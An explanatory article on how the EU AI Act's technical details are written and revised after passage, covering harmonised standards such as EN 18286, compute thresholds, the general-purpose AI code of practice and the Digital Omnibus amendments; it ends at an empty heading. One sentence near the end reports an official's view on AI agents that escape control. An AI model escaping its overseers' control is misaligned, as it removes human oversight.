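# Who writes and updates the technical details of AI rules after a law passes

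## Why do AI laws leave technical details to be written later?

Laws on artificial intelligence usually state a duty in general words. After the legislature has voted, other people write and revise the measurable details (which test, what score, how much computing power) in standards, codes of practice and secondary rules. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, relies on all three. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

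The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as a high-risk AI system, meaning one used in a sensitive area such as hiring, or as a safety part of a regulated product. *Article 15*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the developer (the company that builds the system, legally the "provider") to design it for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article gives no test or number for that level. It requires the Commission only to "encourage" the development of benchmarks, and the developer to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the law's preamble, ties the right level to the system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A company selling a CV sorter still doesn't know whether wrongly rejecting one good applicant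 in twenty is appropriate, so it has to decide for itself unless somebody tells it.

### Reasons to delegate, and what it costs

Legislators leave technical details for later partly because few of them know how to measure the robustness of a statistical model. *The European Union's secondary law*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law portal, describes delegation as a way for legislators to settle policy "without entering into overly detailed and often highly technical debates". Technical details also make a law harder to pass. Two governments that would both accept "appropriate" accuracy might not both accept 95 per cent, and a law without the figure can pass before they agree on one.

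Speed is another reason. The AI Act took three years from proposal to publication, and changing its text means going back to Parliament and the Council. Secondary rules can be made faster, at least in principle. *Use of delegated acts in European legislation*, from KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety and standards, says one kind of secondary rule usually serves to adapt laws to technical and scientific progress.

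The drawback is that whoever fills in the details also makes policy. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through the CV sorter, 900 from one ethnic group and 100 from another, and its results are correct for 95 per cent of the first group but only 70 per cent of the second. That makes it correct for 925 people, or 92.5 per cent. It would pass a rule requiring 90 per cent accuracy overall but fail one requiring 90 per cent in each group. Statistical skill can't settle which rule is better, because the choice depends on how much unequal treatment to tolerate.

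Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that even "technical" safety standards contain value-laden choices about acceptable risk, and that standardisation was arguably "where the real rule-making" would occur. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more hopeful about standards, but it also argues that standards protecting fundamental rights are "not self-evident" and that their legitimacy depends on wide participation in the drafting.

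### The New Approach of 1985

The EU was already dividing the work this way before it regulated AI. Until the 1980s, it wrote the technical details of products into the laws themselves, a method that *The Blue Guide*, a set of Commission slides (Deli-Vidács, 2024), calls the "Old Approach". Every national government had to agree to these directives, so an argument over a single specification could hold up a whole law. The governments changed the method in the *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), hoping to halt "the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

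The resolution rests on four principles:

- Legislators set only the "essential requirements" that a product must meet, such as safety.
- Standards bodies write the technical specifications, taking account of the current stage of technology.
- Those specifications stay voluntary.
- National authorities must presume that a product built to the standards meets the essential requirements. A producer may ignore the standards, but then has to prove that the product complies.

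In 2008 the EU built its New Legislative Framework on the same base, adding common rules for testing, accreditation and market checks. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow this model.

The AI Act depends on its standards more heavily than the 1985 design intended, though. The Council wanted essential requirements worded precisely enough for certification bodies to apply them "straight away", even where no standard existed yet. The Act's requirement of an "appropriate level of accuracy" hardly meets that test. An engineer can tell that a machine with an exposed blade is unsafe without consulting a standard, but judging whether an error rate of 7.5 per cent is appropriate takes much more information.

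### The instruments

A **harmonised standard** is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. It then reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

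Citation gives the standard its legal force. Under Article 40, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that conforms to a cited standard has a **presumption of conformity**, which means authorities must assume it meets the matching legal requirement. An authority that doubts the CV sorter must then prove that it falls short, whereas a developer who ignored the standard must prove that the system complies. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on data quality doesn't show that a system meets the requirements on human oversight.

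Such standards can be very specific. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to one European toy standard for trampolines, another for children's chemistry sets and a third that covers "olfactory board games". They also doubt that "voluntary" is the right word for standards. Most companies will follow a standard because doing so is cheaper and safer than working out alone what a vague requirement means.

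A **common specification** is a set of technical rules that the European Commission adopts itself as a fallback. *Article 41* of the EU AI Act allows one where the standards bodies have refused a request, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights or delivered something other than what the Commission asked for. The Official Journal must also cite no suitable standard, with none likely to appear there within a reasonable time. A developer who departs from a common specification must justify an alternative at least as good. Article 41(3) gives common specifications the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, although the Commission's public guidance describes that presumption as "unique to harmonised standards".

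A **code of practice** is a voluntary document that its signatories use to show that they comply with the law. The main one covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, oversees the drafting, and developers take part. The Office and a board of member-state representatives then judge whether the code is adequate. If it is not, the Commission has committed to providing common rules instead. Signatories get what the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls "streamlined compliance", which is weaker than a presumption of conformity. Developers who don't sign must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

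**Delegated acts** and **implementing acts** are both binding measures of the European Commission. A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of the law itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, extendable by another three, and either can block the measure or revoke the power altogether. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing its text, and a committee of member states checks the draft. The Commission uses implementing acts to adopt common specifications, and it may use one to approve a code of practice and give it what it calls "general validity" across the EU.

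Finally, the Commission issues **guidelines** on how it interprets the Act. They are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to read them closely. Some include numerical thresholds, such as the advice that a company modifying someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including the one on accuracy.

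| Instrument | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Does it bind? | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, through JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC adopt it; the Commission decides whether to cite it | No | Presumption of conformity, once cited |
| Common specification | The Commission, after consulting an advisory forum | The Commission, subject to a committee of member states | Partly: a developer may depart from it but must justify an equivalent solution | Presumption of conformity |
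| Code of practice | Independent experts, with developers and others taking part; the AI Office oversees | The AI Office and the AI Board assess it; the Commission may approve it by implementing act | No | An easier way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting member-state experts | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes | Nothing extra; compliance is compulsory |
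| Implementing act | The Commission | The Commission, subject to a committee of member states | Yes | Nothing extra; compliance is compulsory |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | The Commission | No | Advance notice of how the Commission will enforce the Act |

### What legislators may not hand over

EU law limits what legislators can leave to be written later. Article 290 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), on EUR-Lex, lets them delegate to the Commission only the power to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of a law. They must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and decide the essential elements themselves.

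The treaty doesn't define "essential". *Where Human Rights Meet Administrative Law* (Den Heijer and Tauschinsky, 2013) discusses the ruling that did most to clarify the term, Case C-355/10. Parliament had challenged rules on policing the EU's sea borders, which the Council had adopted as a mere detail of existing border law. The Court annulled them, ruling that they involved political choices between conflicting interests and affected people's fundamental rights enough that the legislature had to decide them. The case arose under an older procedure, but the reasoning also applies to delegated acts.

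That reasoning is hard to apply to the CV sorter, because choosing between the two accuracy rules involves weighing conflicting interests and affects the right not to suffer discrimination. The problem doesn't arise in quite that form in the AI Act, because Article 15 is not among the provisions the Commission may amend by delegated act. Any accuracy figure will have to come from a standard, a common specification, a guideline or the developer. Formally, a harmonised standard is not a delegation under Article 290, since a private body writes it and nobody has to follow it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this arrangement legally fragile. They warned that if courts came to treat standards, in effect, as legal rules, the whole model might count as an unlawful transfer of public power to private bodies.

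### Compute thresholds

For the most capable general-purpose models, the legislators instead wrote a number into the law and gave the Commission the power to change it.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. A compute threshold is a legal line set at a particular total. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets it at 10^25. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the threshold would therefore take roughly 53,000 of those chips running at that speed for a week, or 4,400 for twelve weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation would cost about $7 million, based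 on a rental price for newer chips that they considered optimistic.

The law presumes that a model above the line has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, and the Commission may add a model that falls below the line.

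Some AI laws regulate models according to the number of operations used to train them, even though the worry is about what the models can do. They do so mainly because operations can be counted early. The European Commission's *Recital 111* acknowledges that a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release, which is late for a safety rule. *Recital 112*, on Mishcon de Reya's website, notes that developers allocate computation before training begins, so they can know in advance that they will cross the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also says the main reason for using such thresholds in law is that they make it easy to identify models beforehand, "albeit imperfectly". Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the figure without seeing a developer's secrets, and that the rule spares small firms, which can't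 afford training runs of that size.

They acknowledge that compute is only a rough guide to harm. It predicts how well a model fits its training data, which predicts what the model can do, which in turn predicts the harm it might cause, but each of these predictions is imprecise. They therefore advise using the threshold only as a first filter and choosing safeguards based on tests of the model itself.

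Even a numerical threshold leaves details open. Recital 111 counts the computation spent on fine-tuning and on producing synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. That reason is weaker now that developers have moved much more computation into the later stages of training. It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it, but they also bring smaller companies and possibly harmless models over it, which is a reason to raise it. The legislators called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and told the Commission to amend it when necessary.

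### Slowness and capture

One common worry about leaving details for later is that they will arrive too late. The European Commission asked for the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed that deadline and the next one, and published the first standard only in October 2026. By then, Parliament and the Council had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a rule that arrives two years late was written for models trained with about a sixteenth as much computation.

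The other worry is capture, in which a regulated industry steers the rules toward its own interest at the public's expense. Developers employ many of the people who know how to test a model, and can pay them to attend years of meetings. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that consumer organisations mostly can't. Evidence of capture would have to come from provisions in the text that shifted in the companies' favour at the public's expense. The presence of company experts is not enough, since the governments of 1985 wanted manufacturers to take part, along with users, consumers and unions, because manufacturers know how the products work. The usual remedies also conflict, because consulting more people takes longer, while a short deadline favours whoever already has staff on the subject.

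## Who writes the European standards for high-risk AI?

JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, will probably supply the missing accuracy figure for the CV sorter, if anyone does. As of early December 2026, the Commission has apparently given legal force to only one of the committee's standards, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 while it was a draft). It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, changes and monitors its products. It doesn't specify how accurate a CV sorter must be, but it has gone through every step that an accuracy standard would need to.

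### The request

Every harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission, which the standards bodies are free to refuse. CEN and CENELEC accepted the first request for AI standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a bill, so for about a year the experts were drafting standards for a law whose wording could still change. In June 2025 the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with one matched to the final Act.

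The new request keeps the same ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system complies). It also requires CEN and CENELEC to report on their progress every three months.

The committee can still largely decide what kind of standard to write. Its specifications may concern a technology, a process or a method, and need to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" only "where applicable". An accuracy standard could apparently satisfy the request by explaining how the maker of the CV sorter should measure the tool's errors and justify a limit on them, without specifying the limit.

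The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as a stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that the field accepts as good practice. An engineer can look up the state of the art for the strength of a steel beam, but it is much less clear that one exists for the fairness of hiring software.

### The experts and the observers

Experts join JTC 21 by applying to their own country's standards body, which appoints them. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, counts hundreds of them and calls the committee structure the largest anyone in the standards community has seen. Smith chairs the AIQI Consortium and takes part in the standards work. Denmark's standards body runs the committee's secretariat. In slides for national officials, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the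 secretariat describes the participants as large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs, who "collectively agree" on the content. The convenor of the working group that drafted prEN 18286 comes from an association of small businesses.

The European Commission also sends observers to JTC 21. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in response to an inquiry that seven of its officials were registered. Five of them come from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. Observers may attend the plenary, the working groups and the smaller task groups to explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write any of the text. The Commission regards itself as "not empowered to interfere" with the technical content as long as the committee follows the right procedure and its text fits the Act.

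The observers probably have more influence than their lack of a vote suggests, because everyone in the room knows the Commission will decide whether to cite the finished standard. The Commission says its officials attend partly to catch faults that would otherwise lead it to reject the text. An official who gives a view on the law is also often giving one on a proposed test, because whether the test fits a requirement as loose as "an appropriate level of accuracy" is partly a technical question.

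### The review of February 2025

In February 2025, two months before the standards were due, the Commission reviewed all of the drafts at once. About a dozen officials did the reading, some from its digital department and some from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house scientific service. They worked from a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the checklist, a standard should:

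- be coherent with EU law, without interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably;
- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- contain reproducible tests, so that compliance is objectively verifiable;
- set requirements for the design and properties of the product, and not for the competence or resources of the company.

The officials mainly found fault with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and each standard's structure and scope. A committee would want to settle such matters early, because a change in one standard's scope can force changes in the others, so the drafts were evidently far from ready for April.

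The last item on the checklist doesn't suit quality management well. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the company itself to have a quality management system, so a standard on the subject has to set requirements for the company. The October 2025 draft of the standard, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has one clause on resources and another on competence. The Commission still cited the finished standard, so it presumably doesn't treat the checklist as absolute.

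### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, had already published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Adopting it would have saved a great deal of work. The European Commission says European standardisation relies on international standards by preference, but the 2025 request allows this only where the international standard is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements.

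Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the AI Office pointed to mismatches between the international standard and the Act's final wording. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had assessed the standard against Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the overall objective of the management system.

ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's goals, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company selling a CV sorter might reasonably decide that wrongly rejected applicants pose little risk to its own goals, since they aren't its customers and most will never find out. But the Act is meant to protect those applicants, among others.

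The draft of EN 18286 therefore explains quality as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. It includes explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex on consulting the people affected. Two more annexes match its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, so a company that already follows either one can build on its existing processes. The Commission had a sound reason for rejecting the international standard, but its decision meant that JTC 21 had to write a new one.

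### Enquiry, vote and citation

On 30 October 2025, prEN 18286 became the first of the AI Act standards to enter public enquiry, according to Longterm Wiki, which summarises a Commission page. During an enquiry, each national standards body runs its own consultation, circulating the draft and collecting comments from anyone who wants to send them, so the dates can differ between countries. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 20 February 2026, took comments until 20 April and offered copies from €149.80, according to its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

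The national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries vote on draft standards as members of CEN and CENELEC. The experts who write a draft have no personal vote on it, and neither do their employers. Members first vote at the enquiry stage. Normally the committee then works through the comments, and members vote again on the revised text in the formal vote.

CEN records that the formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, only seven weeks after the German comment period ended, so the committee can't have had long to act on the last German comments. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the formal adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the standard had been published. National standards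 bodies then have to adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

A standard can gain legal force only after the Commission has assessed the finished text, using the same checklist as in February 2025. The Commission may hire outside consultants, but for AI it chose to rely on its own staff. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" at this stage.

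EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, eleven weeks after the standards bodies announced its publication. The European Parliament's timeline uses the October citation as the date of the first AI Act standard. The procedure took almost three years and five months from the first request to the citation. A company that follows EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. An annex lists which clauses match which legal requirements.

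### Why the standards are late

In September 2024, seven months before the original deadline, CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays. Kroet later reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that a target of August 2025 had slipped to 2026. Sources give different dates for the next official deadline. The June 2025 request gives 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, but the JTC 21 secretariat told national officials in September 2025 that the new deadline was August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the request remains valid until February 2027 and the committee could not have been expected to finish the work in one summer.

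The secretariat told the officials that the standards were delayed because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, and because agreement among so many interests takes time. It also said the work had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Smith also cites the tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources.

More fundamentally, Smith says the Commission is asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Yet the request expects the committee to write down what the field already accepts as good practice. If the people who test hiring software haven't agreed on how to compare error rates between ethnic groups, the committee has to work out a method itself and persuade everyone else to accept it. That work is closer to research than to standardisation, and it is hard to schedule.

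Smith says the experts also had heated debates over the committee's working methods, participation rules and governance. He attributes these to a tension between speed and the need for technical soundness and broad agreement.

The Commission acknowledges that the subject is complex and new. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the problems inside JTC 21. But the Commission probably caused some of the delay itself. Its first request was based on a bill, and its second came almost a year after the Act was published. The AI Office warned about ISO/IEC 42001 a year into the work, and the full review of the drafts came two months before the deadline. There were good reasons for each step, but the experts needed most of that information at the start.

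Late standards are common in EU product law. Smith gives the example of the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, whose harmonised standards arrived only in 2025. Until then, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive checks by an outside certification body, because they couldn't assess their own products without a standard. For AI, Parliament and the Council changed the law's timetable instead. The preamble to the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, mentions the "delayed preparation of standards".

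### The October 2025 package

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee committees such as JTC 21, met jointly from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. The boards wanted the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026 and changed the procedure at two points, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

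As a first change, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work and have them finish the six most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry.

The boards also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote. If the national bodies vote in favour of a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it directly, leaving any comments from the enquiry for the next version. Longterm Wiki traces this power to Article 11.2 of CEN and CENELEC's Internal Regulations, so the boards seem to have applied an existing rule to the AI standards.

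The objection is that this weakens consensus, which is the main reason for trusting a private committee with the work. Suppose a consumer group persuades its national body that the accuracy standard should require separate error rates for each ethnic group. Normally the committee would have to deal with that comment before the formal vote. Under the package, if the enquiry vote is positive, the draft is published without the change. Once the Commission has cited that first edition, the company selling the CV sorter can claim a presumption of conformity under it until the second is published. People outside the small drafting group lose the most, since commenting is their main way of changing the text.

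CEN-CENELEC reply that the drafting group exists only to consolidate the drafts in time, that the working groups still see every draft, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. They say they consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests before deciding. They describe the package as temporary and promise that JTC 21 will start on the next version immediately after publication.

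This answers part of the objection. The national bodies still vote, and they can stop a draft at the enquiry if enough of them dislike it. But a country that broadly supports a draft and wants one serious change now has a harder choice. It can vote no and help delay a standard that people are already impatient for, or vote yes and wait for the promised early revision, which is less useful the longer it takes.

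The problem seems not to have affected EN 18286, because CEN's record shows that the standard had a formal vote. It was also about to enter its enquiry when the boards met, so it was presumably not among the six most delayed drafts. The package matters more for the standards still to come.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The October citation covers quality management, one of the ten subjects in the request. The Commission does not appear to have cited a standard on any of the other nine.

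The secretariat's September 2025 plan had five main standards, covering a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Others would cover datasets, bias and computer vision. The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, was still a working draft when prEN 18286 went out for enquiry in October 2025. CEN's catalogue entry for EN 18286 still listed prEN 18228 as under development after the June 2026 vote. In its July announcement, CEN-CENELEC described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come.

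JTC 21 is also planning a technical report to explain how all these documents fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the planned report will contain no requirements or guidance and won't lead to a presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 covers procedures, so it is of limited use to a company until the other standards exist. The maker of the CV sorter can follow its clauses on verification and validation, changes to the system and reporting serious incidents. But the company will have to wait for a cited standard on how to measure accuracy or what counts as a good dataset.

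A standard published on 31 December 2026, the last day of the target quarter, would still need the Commission's assessment. If that took as long as it did for EN 18286, the citation would come in mid-March 2027, between eight and nine months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not then planning to write common specifications, though it could issue guidance to fill the gaps.

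### Revising a published standard

To revise a harmonised standard, the committee repeats most of the procedure. It drafts a new edition, the national bodies hold an enquiry and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it, so until then the older edition may be the only one with legal force.

A revision would take roughly a year and a half, judging by EN 18286 and assuming six months to agree on the changes and draft them. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from the start of its enquiry to its citation, and by then the standards bodies were already shortening administrative steps. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the committee may need a new request or an extension before it can count on a citation for a second edition.

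A standard can take far longer to complete. Smith reports that the revision of EN 197-1, the European standard for cement, has gone on for more than a decade, and he suspects that AI is harder to standardize. Some standards also stay unchanged for years because nobody urgently needs a new edition. In October 2025, for example, the draft standard prEN 18286 matched its clauses with those of the 2015 edition of ISO 9001.

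A ten-year-old standard on quality management may do little harm, because a rule that someone must test each change before release remains sensible whatever the technology. Standards on accuracy and cybersecurity will age faster. A list of known attacks on AI systems could be out of date before the Commission cites the standard that contains it, and an error limit that is strict today may be lax after two more generations of models. Slower revisions give the committee more reason to write about procedures instead of numbers, so the company will more often have to choose the number itself.

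## Who writes and revises the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI?

The EU settled the details for general-purpose AI models much faster than it has for high-risk systems. The final code of practice was published on 10 July 2025, eight months after the first draft in November 2024. The quality-management standard for high-risk systems took several times as long. The code was probably faster because its drafters didn't have to win a vote. But they did need companies to sign it, and any new version will need signatures again.

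### How the code came about

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Office may invite model developers and national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, academics, other companies and independent experts may support the work. For the general-purpose code, the Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts and led working groups on different parts of the subject.

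The chairs published a draft, collected comments from the stakeholders through the working groups and an online survey, and rewrote it. They also held separate workshops with the companies that develop the models. They published the second draft in December 2024 and the third in March 2025.

In the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that the text lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. The draft had two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and another 16 for those whose models pose systemic risk. The chairs had also dropped key performance indicators, or measurable targets, and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. A target might have set the share of dangerous requests that a model must refuse, which the AI Office could have checked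 and later raised. A code without targets will probably go out of date more slowly, but companies have to choose more of the numbers themselves.

The chairs decided which comments to accept, and nobody voted on the text. But a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign it, so the chairs had to consider what those companies would agree to. The companies had a good opportunity to tell them at the separate workshops.

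Even this quicker procedure ran late. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that the code was due in May 2025. Developers had the final text for just over three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which the code explains, began to apply on 2 August.

### The three chapters

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the third is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

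The **Transparency** chapter covers the documentation that the Act requires of developers and includes a standard form for recording the information in one place. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, signatories promise to update the form whenever something relevant changes, including the model itself, and to keep old versions for ten years. Some of the information is for other companies that build on the model. For example, if the maker of the CV sorter uses another company's language model, it needs to know what that model can and can't do before it can document its own product.

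The **Copyright** chapter helps developers meet their duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that one document must cover all the models a company sells in the EU, which may be awkward for a company with many versions. Signatories also promise to collect only works they can access lawfully, so their web crawlers mustn't get around paywalls.

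The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. The first requires signatories to write, apply and update a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* adds that the company must confirm the framework before a model goes on the market, notify the AI Office of it, and reassess the risks at predefined trigger points. But the code lets each company set its own risk tiers, the levels of danger at which stronger safeguards apply.

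### Who signed, and what the others must do

Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The Commission confirmed that day that developers could use the code to show compliance.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended effects. Meta refused to sign.

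By September 2026 the list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. The Commission doesn't explain the drop there, and several of the listed companies are small, so the change may not mean much. The absence of Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, is more important.

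Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties as those that do. According to the European Commission's FAQ on signing, they must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the Office will know less about how they work. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright.

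The code therefore has some influence even on Meta, which refused to sign it. If Meta uses a gap analysis, it will have to justify each departure from the code.

Signing the code makes dealing with the regulator easier. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect smaller fines. Signatories also had leeway for the first year. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a Commission promise not to reproach those that hadn't carried out every commitment before 2 August 2026. The FAQ on signing gives a weaker assurance, that the Office will "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken the code.

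That period is over. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Staying outside the code is probably riskier now, because the Office can act on the answers.

### Revising the text

Article 56(8) tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of the code. The European Commission's FAQ gives the outline of a procedure:

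1. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years. New technology, a change in the risks or experience with applying the Act can also prompt an update.
2. Somebody drafts the new text. The FAQ mentions a possible "streamlined process" but names no drafters, so the independent chairs and working groups may or may not return.
3. The AI Office shares the new text with the signatories and invites them to sign it.
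4. Each signatory decides whether to sign. It may also withdraw from the code at any time.

The first review is due by July 2027 if the two years run from publication. As of early December 2026, the Office appears not to have changed the code. In September, the Commission's page still offered the July 2025 text and mentioned no revision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), written by Risto Uuk for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, reported none in late November either. It does describe an open letter in which three organisations and several researchers ask EU leaders to enforce the code in full. According to Uuk's summary, they ask for better checks on what companies declare about themselves, but not for a stricter text.

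The Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry to tighten the rules. In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with AI agents that escape control, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarises a New York Times report which found that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because other countries might not follow.

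### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendments changed who assesses the code but not its text. Under the original Article 56(6), the AI Office and the member states' AI Board assessed a code together, and the Commission could then approve it by implementing act.

The new version, on EUR-Lex, removes that last step, so a positive assessment is now enough for signatories to rely on a code. The legislators reasoned that codes don't strictly need formal approval because they have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission apparently never used its power to formally approve the general-purpose code.

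The amendment also gives the Commission sole responsibility for assessing the code, which it used to share with the Board, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. National governments therefore have less say over whether a new version of the code is good enough, and they have lost the committee check that comes with an implementing act. The Commission and the Board must still monitor together whether the code achieves its objectives.

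The Commission seems to have kept its main fallback, the power to impose common rules where a code proves inadequate. The amending regulation replaces only the sixth paragraph of Article 56, and that power is in another paragraph.

### Who has the stronger hand?

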